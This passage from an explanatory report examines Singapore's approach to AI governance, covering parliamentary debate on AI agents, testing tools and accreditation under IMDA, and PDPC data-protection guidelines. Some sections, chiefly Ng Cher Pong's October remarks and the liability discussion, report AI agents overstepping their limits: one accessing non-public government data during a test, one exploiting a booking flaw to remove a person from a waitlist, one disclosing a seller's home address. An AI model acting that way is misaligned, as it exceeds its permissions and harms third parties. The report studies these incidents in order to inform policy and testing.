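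Alex Yam, another MP, asked Tan whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but told the authorities only weeks later. Tan said Singapore would welcome companies taking responsibility, but could not "just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He said organisations, particularly those running critical infrastructure, had to protect themselves. A duty to report could give victims weeks of extra warning when a developer's agent escapes during a test. Tan is right that attackers will not report themselves, but such a developer is not an attacker in that sense. He said the government would keep reviewing its incident reporting rules.

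He also said that sector regulators work with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, "whether voluntary or not" (reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, Tan, 2026). Regulators of sectors such as banking or energy may therefore set some binding requirements for agents before any general law does.

On 4 November the ruling-party MP Tin Pei Ling made a more specific proposal, a registry where others could check an AI agent's identity and what its owner had authorised it to do. She argued that agents act on people's behalf and must be identifiable and accountable, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026).

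Jasmin Lau supported the aim without committing to the registry. She said confidence depended on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. AsiaOne reported that the financial regulator is developing a system to check agents' authority before transactions go through, and that IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. The government will assess later whether it also needs a national registry. Lau said someone must always answer for an agent. A registry could identify that person, but the law would still have to define their liability.

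### Pressure for and against rules

Several of these MPs asked questions without saying what law they wanted, so not all of them can be counted as campaigners for regulation. Christopher de Souza was more direct, demanding "clear out of bound markers" in the March budget debate, including no deepfakes, scams or deception, according to *Trust and safety for Singaporeans in the age of generative AI* (2026) on Petir, the ruling party's website. The government replied that it was studying whether chatbots needed safeguards.

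Teo generally tells those who want rules sooner that a premature rule may fail to protect people. This is a fair answer where nobody knows how to test for a risk, but it applies less well to incident reporting or telling users they are dealing with an AI agent, because a company can do both without a scientific breakthrough. The agentic framework already recommends that organisations tell users when they are dealing with an agent.

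The worry that rules will slow adoption has come largely from officials, including Yeong Zee Kin and Tan Kiat How in the years of the first framework. Abroad, US President Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. Teo replied in her 18 May speech that Singapore does not view safety as "a brake on innovation" and that a trusted place to develop AI may attract more business than one that is merely fast. She offered no evidence that companies choose locations this way. But she shares some of the worry, and in February she warned about untargeted requirements, including their effect on the pace of innovation.

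### A small state's international position

Teo believes local rules can't make AI safe on their own. In March she said that only a handful of countries develop the most advanced models, and that their cooperation on safety "is not deep". In May she argued that small states may not shape that development individually, but can influence standards together. Singapore convenes the UN's Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members. She values the UN for its legitimacy and inclusiveness, and wants it to help countries make their different approaches work together.

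In February, Teo said that trying to confine AI to a country's own shores gave "a false sense of security" and would cut many countries off from the best applications. On 22 September, at the UN General Assembly, an interviewer asked her about rivalry between the United States and China. She said that relying on a single platform or ecosystem was not sustainable, and that Singapore tried to stay connected to "diverse sources of technology and innovation", according to AsiaOne's *Public good is Singapore's 'North Star' for its AI vision* (2026).

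Around the same time, Singapore joined the European Union and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards for frontier models. Singapore has also proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. Such a treaty sets out general commitments and usually leaves the details to later agreements. If countries adopted one, it could commit Singapore to more than Teo has proposed at home.

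In the meantime she is willing to start with fewer countries. On 17 November she called for "a coalition of the willing" and mentioned a recent joint call with Norway and Finland for practical steps on issues like reporting safety incidents, according to Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*. She again used aviation as an example, where manufacturers, airlines and international bodies share the work of keeping people safe.

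She was speaking at a conference in San Francisco just after the US government announced new controls on AI chips. The controls would require companies in Singapore and four other countries to get US licences to import the advanced chips used to train leading models. The US wanted to stop China from obtaining the chips through third countries or using them remotely. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

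Teo said Singapore would work to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to critical AI infrastructure. She could not guarantee that access, because the US decides who gets a licence. She also said Singapore did not condone anyone using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). She met Jeffrey Kessler, a US under secretary of commerce, the same day. The two governments had only agreed to work out practical arrangements, according to the summary of CNA's *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback* (2026), though its headline suggested that the matter was settled.

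## What do IMDA's chief executives and Denise Wong say about testing and responsibility?

Lew Chuen Hong, Ng Cher Pong and Denise Wong all argue that testing gives people a reason to trust AI, and IMDA has kept testing voluntary for companies under all three. Wong says humans must be accountable for what AI agents do, but she has not settled who should pay when an agent causes harm. Her answer is firmer for personal data, because the PDPC can enforce the PDPA.

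### Lew Chuen Hong on data and trust

Lew (2023), in *Opening remarks for PDPC Commissioner at IAPP Asia Privacy Forum*, told privacy professionals that he disagreed with the common comparison between data and oil. Oil is used up, but he thought data was more like capital because it creates more value the more companies share and reuse it. He said that sharing depends on trust, and that the role of regulators was to "provide guardrails for that trust". The comparison with capital is less favourable to data sharing than he intended, because owners of capital usually expect a return, while customers may get little from the reuse of their data, or not know about it.

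Lew cited deepfakes in scams and chatbots that invented court cases as risks of generative AI. The European Union was preparing a law, while Japan and the United Kingdom preferred guidance. He said Singapore had chosen a "balanced approach" that served both data protection and innovation.

Lew presented AI Verify as a way for companies to be more open about how their models perform, and did not claim that it could certify a system as safe. The toolkit tested for fairness, explainability and robustness, mainly in supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples, so the chatbots that worried regulators in 2023 were largely outside its scope. Lew's main argument for the AI Verify Foundation was that the science of testing "still lags behind AI developments", and that IMDA could publish the toolkit's code and "crowdsource" better tests from specialists around the world.

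A month earlier, Lee Wan Sie, then IMDA's director for trusted AI and data, had told CNBC, "We are currently not looking at regulating AI," as quoted in *Singapore is not looking to regulate A.I. just yet* (2023), Newsio's republished copy of CNBC's report. Her statement matches the ministry's reply to Parliament that July. MDDI's *MCI Response to PQ on Feasibility of Establishing Body* (2023) said the ministry could not regulate AI with a "one-size-fits-all approach" or anticipate every risk. Lee's statement was accurate if "regulating AI" meant a general AI law. The PDPA already covered AI systems that used personal data, and her word "currently" left room for the narrower law on election deepfakes that Parliament passed in 2024.

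### Ng Cher Pong on standards and AI agents

In April 2026 Ng opened a meeting in Singapore of the international committee that writes AI standards. According to AsiaOne, he called standards the "quiet infrastructure" that provides consistency and trust at scale, and said they help governments, AI labs, companies and workers speak the same language. That month IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, another government agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI.

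There is a good practical case for this, because customers cannot easily compare results from testing firms that use different methods, and a company that sells in several countries may have to repeat its tests in each. But using a common method does not settle how well a system must perform. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, written for chatbots and other applications built on large language models, offers separate guidance on which scores are good enough.

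Ng turned to AI agents on 14 October. When people give AI more agency, he argued, they need "greater assurance over how that agency is exercised". Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported three incidents that he gave as reasons:

- An experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system.
- An agent trying to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist.
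- Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

He then announced a four-step starter kit for testing agents. A company identifies the risks, designs tests for them, analyses the results and the logs of what the agent did, and keeps monitoring and retesting it. This differs from ordinary software testing mainly in examining how an agent reaches its result. A tester who checked only whether the gym agent had booked a class might pass it, but one using the kit would also check which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions, which could reveal what it had done to the waitlist.

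The kit is less relevant to the OpenAI incident because it helps organisations assess agents before they deploy them, and an experimental agent can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. A Singapore bank that tests its own agents carefully has no control over what happens during another developer's tests.

Ng also named the first five firms that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited to test AI systems: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The Foundation assesses a firm's competence, track record, ability to deliver and finances. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), accreditation lasts one year and covers specific kinds of testing, and Ng stressed that it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. Accreditation also does not certify the systems that a firm tests.

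His third announcement was the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which brings together more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. They will share intelligence on new attack techniques and look for ways to protect critical systems in the infocomm and media sector. The taskforce expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

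### Why Wong rejects a balance between privacy and AI

Wong has changed how she describes her job. In 2024 she told Roy Choudhury that in her field "we balance economic opportunities with public safety and trust". *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator* (Galvez, 2026) quotes her on how to weigh privacy against AI. "I don't really see it as needing to balance," she said. "They come hand in hand."

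Wong's best evidence is privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies use data while revealing less about the people it describes. Some are simple, such as removing names from records or creating synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Others are more complex, such as secure multiparty computation, which lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Wong (2025), in *Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong, at IAPP Asia 2025*, called their adoption a "positive sum game", since companies could innovate while protecting people.

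IMDA runs a sandbox where companies try these technologies on real projects. PDPC staff review the technical design, sometimes in detail, before the product reaches the market. Wong gave Galvez the example of telling engineers to "add a salt to your hash". A hash turns data such as a phone number into a scrambled code, but an attacker can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A salt is random data added before hashing, which makes this attack harder. A company that gets this advice early can protect its customers better and avoid an expensive redesign.

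Wong also thinks privacy helps companies commercially. In DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI* (2026), she said companies that build trust into their products from the start can move faster and cope better with changes in regulation. She compared this to seatbelts, saying that if engineers design a system "with the passenger in mind", everything else can move at speed. The analogy suits safety by design but fits a voluntary system poorly, because Singapore requires people to wear seatbelts.

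Wong's claim is convincing when a technology removes the conflict, but less so when a company wants the personal data itself. A developer may want to train a model on millions of customer conversations when some of those customers don't want theirs used. The PDPA's consent rules, and the exceptions to them, then determine whose interest comes first. Wong's description of the regulator's work is less accurate than that of DSCI, an Indian data protection body, which said the PDPC's draft guidelines on generative AI seek to balance people's right to protect their data with companies' need to use it.

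Galvez questioned whether other countries could copy the model, because it needs a regulator with technical expertise and close contact with industry. Governments that lack these may find an AI law or stronger enforcement more practical.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

Wong told DPEX Network that the agentic framework was an attempt to work out the different aspects of accountability when companies use agents. It asks organisations to do four things:

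- **Limit the risks in advance**, for example by restricting what an agent can access.
- **Keep humans meaningfully accountable** for what the agent does.
- **Use technical controls**, including testing and monitoring.
- **Help end users act responsibly**, through transparency and training.

AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* summarises the principle as "humans are ultimately accountable". This rules out the excuse that the software acted by itself, but it does not identify which human is accountable. In the gym case, the user asked for a booking, one company may have developed the underlying model, another may have built the agent, and the gym's booking system had a weakness. All contributed to the result, and the person who lost a place on the waitlist would need to know whom to hold liable.

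Wong has left that question open. She told DPEX Network that IMDA had gathered legal experts to consider whether private law, such as contract and negligence, can deal with harm caused by agents. They produced an initial discussion paper that, she said, "raised a lot of questions", including some about data protection. Her caution is reasonable, since a bad liability rule could make a small company pay for a fault that only the model's developer could have fixed. But companies are deploying agents in the meantime, and people harmed by an agent must rely on existing law, which the experts are not sure is sufficient.

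The PDPC places the main responsibility for personal data on the organisation that deploys the system. According to Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), the PDPC's July guidelines state that companies providing models or systems should document their safeguards and share the information with customers. Deployers must get enough of that information to judge whether the system meets their duties under the PDPA, and should review their own safeguards regularly, particularly if the system can act as an agent. A small business, however, may have little power to get this information from a large AI company.

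The PDPC took a similar view of a data breach that September, when the food company Bee Cheng Hiang exposed nearly 100,000 customers' email addresses. CNA's *Nearly 100,000 Bee Cheng Hiang customers' email addresses exposed* (2026) called it Singapore's first AI-related data breach. The PDPC attributed the breach to human error in using an AI tool to develop the code that sent the emails.

At a regulators' panel in July 2026, Wong defended this mixture of duties and advice, explaining that Singapore pairs "hard-law" duties under data protection law with "soft-law" guidance that it can update quickly (Koek and Curatella, 2026, *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*). But the data protection duties would do little for the person on the gym's waitlist, whose main loss did not involve personal data.

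### The July 2026 guidelines on personal data

The PDPC's guidelines of 20 July 2026, which explain how the PDPA applies when companies train and use generative AI, show how this pairing works. Lee described them as one of Wong's key priorities. The PDPC was concerned that models could expose or reconstruct sensitive information, such as health and credit records, and that companies might struggle to remove data after training a model on it. Lew had mentioned the same problem in 2023, when the PDPC was still deciding whether it needed new guidance. Forty organisations responded to the consultation, according to Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026).

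According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a company that wants to train a model on its users' data must first check whether the PDPA lets it do so without consent, for instance under the exceptions for research or business improvement. It needs to give the new AI-specific notice only if it relies on consent. Press reports, such as Tabla's *AI-Specific Notifications Mandatory for Firms Using Personal Data to Train AI models* (2026), made the duty sound as if it applied to every company that trains AI on personal data.

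| Subject | What the PDPC expects | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large-scale training, where the company relies on consent | An explicit statement that lets users understand which data the company will use, how, and what the model does | Wording, format and placement |
| Users who refuse | No making a service conditional on consent to AI training, beyond what is reasonable to provide that service | Which opt-out channel to offer |
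| Online data behind a paywall, login or similar barrier | A written explanation if the company treats it as publicly available and others could reasonably disagree | The initial assessment |
| Requests to see or correct data | Agreement, unless an exception applies | Technical methods, such as filtering a model's outputs |

The guidelines are advisory, but they can still lead to a penalty. Suppose a retailer trains a chatbot on customers' messages and relies on an old privacy notice that mentions "new product development". The PDPA requires valid consent unless an exception applies, and the PDPC now considers such a notice too vague to obtain it. Without an exception, the retailer has breached the Act. The retailer could argue that the PDPC has misread the law, since the Act prevails over the guidelines if they conflict. But Rajah & Tann expects the guidelines to play "a key role" when the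 PDPC decides whether a company has broken the law.

The exceptions weaken protection for users. A company that can rely on the business improvement exception does not have to give the AI-specific notice, and companies can collect publicly accessible data from websites without consent. Companies could therefore use people's data in a model without showing them the explanation that the PDPC considers necessary for meaningful consent.

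IMDA also issued voluntary guidance on the same day, encouraging chatbot providers to publish an information card explaining what the chatbot can do, how it may handle users' data and how to report problems. Chng reported that Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe agreed to introduce cards within 12 months.

### What the testing tools can't do

Wong is fairly open about the limits of IMDA's tools. In *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future* (Foo, 2025), she said that Project Moonshot, the Foundation's toolkit for testing large language models, was "not perfect, but it's a reference for developers". The toolkit combines standard benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She did not say which failures it might miss. In her 2025 keynote, she said that companies need more than regulators'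 support to benefit from privacy technologies, because they also need staff who understand which one suits their problem.

These are modest admissions. A stronger one would be that passing a test shows only how a system behaved under the conditions the testers chose. This limit matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can encounter a website or another person's data that the test didn't include. The October kit's advice to keep monitoring agents is sensible, but monitoring may detect a mistake only after it has harmed someone.

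### Industry's role in the AI Verify Foundation

Another objection to the choice of tests is that companies that sell AI systems help to steer AI Verify. Google, IBM and Microsoft do so as premier members, according to IMDA, and they have an interest in tests that their products already pass and in avoiding those that would be expensive to meet. IMDA also consulted Google and Microsoft, among other companies, on the October kit, and in June it announced a separate partnership with Microsoft, which CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) presented as part of its AI safety work.

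Testing firms have a different interest because they benefit from more demand for testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants in the Foundation's first testing pilot suggested an accreditation framework. Marketing-Interactive reported that in January 2026 the co-chief executive of Resaro, a testing firm, praised the agentic framework for laying the foundations of agent assurance. In October the Foundation accredited Resaro. This shows how closely the guidance and the market for testing have developed together, but it is not evidence of favouritism, since a testing firm is an obvious source of expertise.

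The roles of policymaker and industry body also overlap. AI Verify Foundation listed Lee Wan Sie, who leads AI governance work at IMDA, as its executive director at an event apparently held in late 2025. She said at another Foundation event that exchanges with companies provide "critical inputs" into Singapore's AI policy (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*).

IMDA answers that the Foundation is a neutral platform with a broad membership. Wong told Foo that the Foundation had more than 200 companies, "not just big tech players", including small firms and businesses that use AI without selling it. But the premier members have more influence over the roadmap than the rest. IMDA's better defence is that it owns the Foundation and has published the code. Outsiders can inspect the tests and propose new ones, though they can't learn from the code why the Foundation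 chose one test over another. No premier member is known to have weakened a test. Giving academics and consumer groups a vote on the roadmap would greatly weaken the objection.

### Companies that choose not to test

Voluntary testing reaches only willing companies, and the available figures suggest there are few of them. In the 2025 pilot, IMDA and the Foundation paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI, according to BioSpectrum Asia. The Foundation has grown from about 70 members to more than 200. By contrast, the PDPA requires organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and over 190,000 have registered one with the PDPC, according to DPEX Network. Many of those organisations have no AI system worth testing, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But membership figures could also overstate the amount of testing, because a company can join the Foundation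 without testing anything.

Uptake was already a concern five months after the Foundation's launch. Leader of the Opposition's *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) lists a parliamentary question from November 2023 about encouraging companies to join.

Wong replies that free tools and common methods make testing cheaper, so more companies will do it. IMDA also maps AI Verify to foreign and international frameworks, so a company can reuse much of the work abroad. This should persuade firms that want to test but worry about the cost, though it gives a careless firm little reason to start unless its customers or insurers demand evidence.

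In July 2025, Foo asked Wong whether Singapore might adopt more prescriptive rules for high-risk AI, as the European Union has. Wong said it was important to build frameworks and tests first, to reach a consensus on "what good looks like", and that Singapore would use "proportionate and targeted legislation" for the worst harms. IMDA has since published the agentic framework and the kit for testing agents, so companies have a much clearer idea of what good testing involves, but testing is still voluntary.
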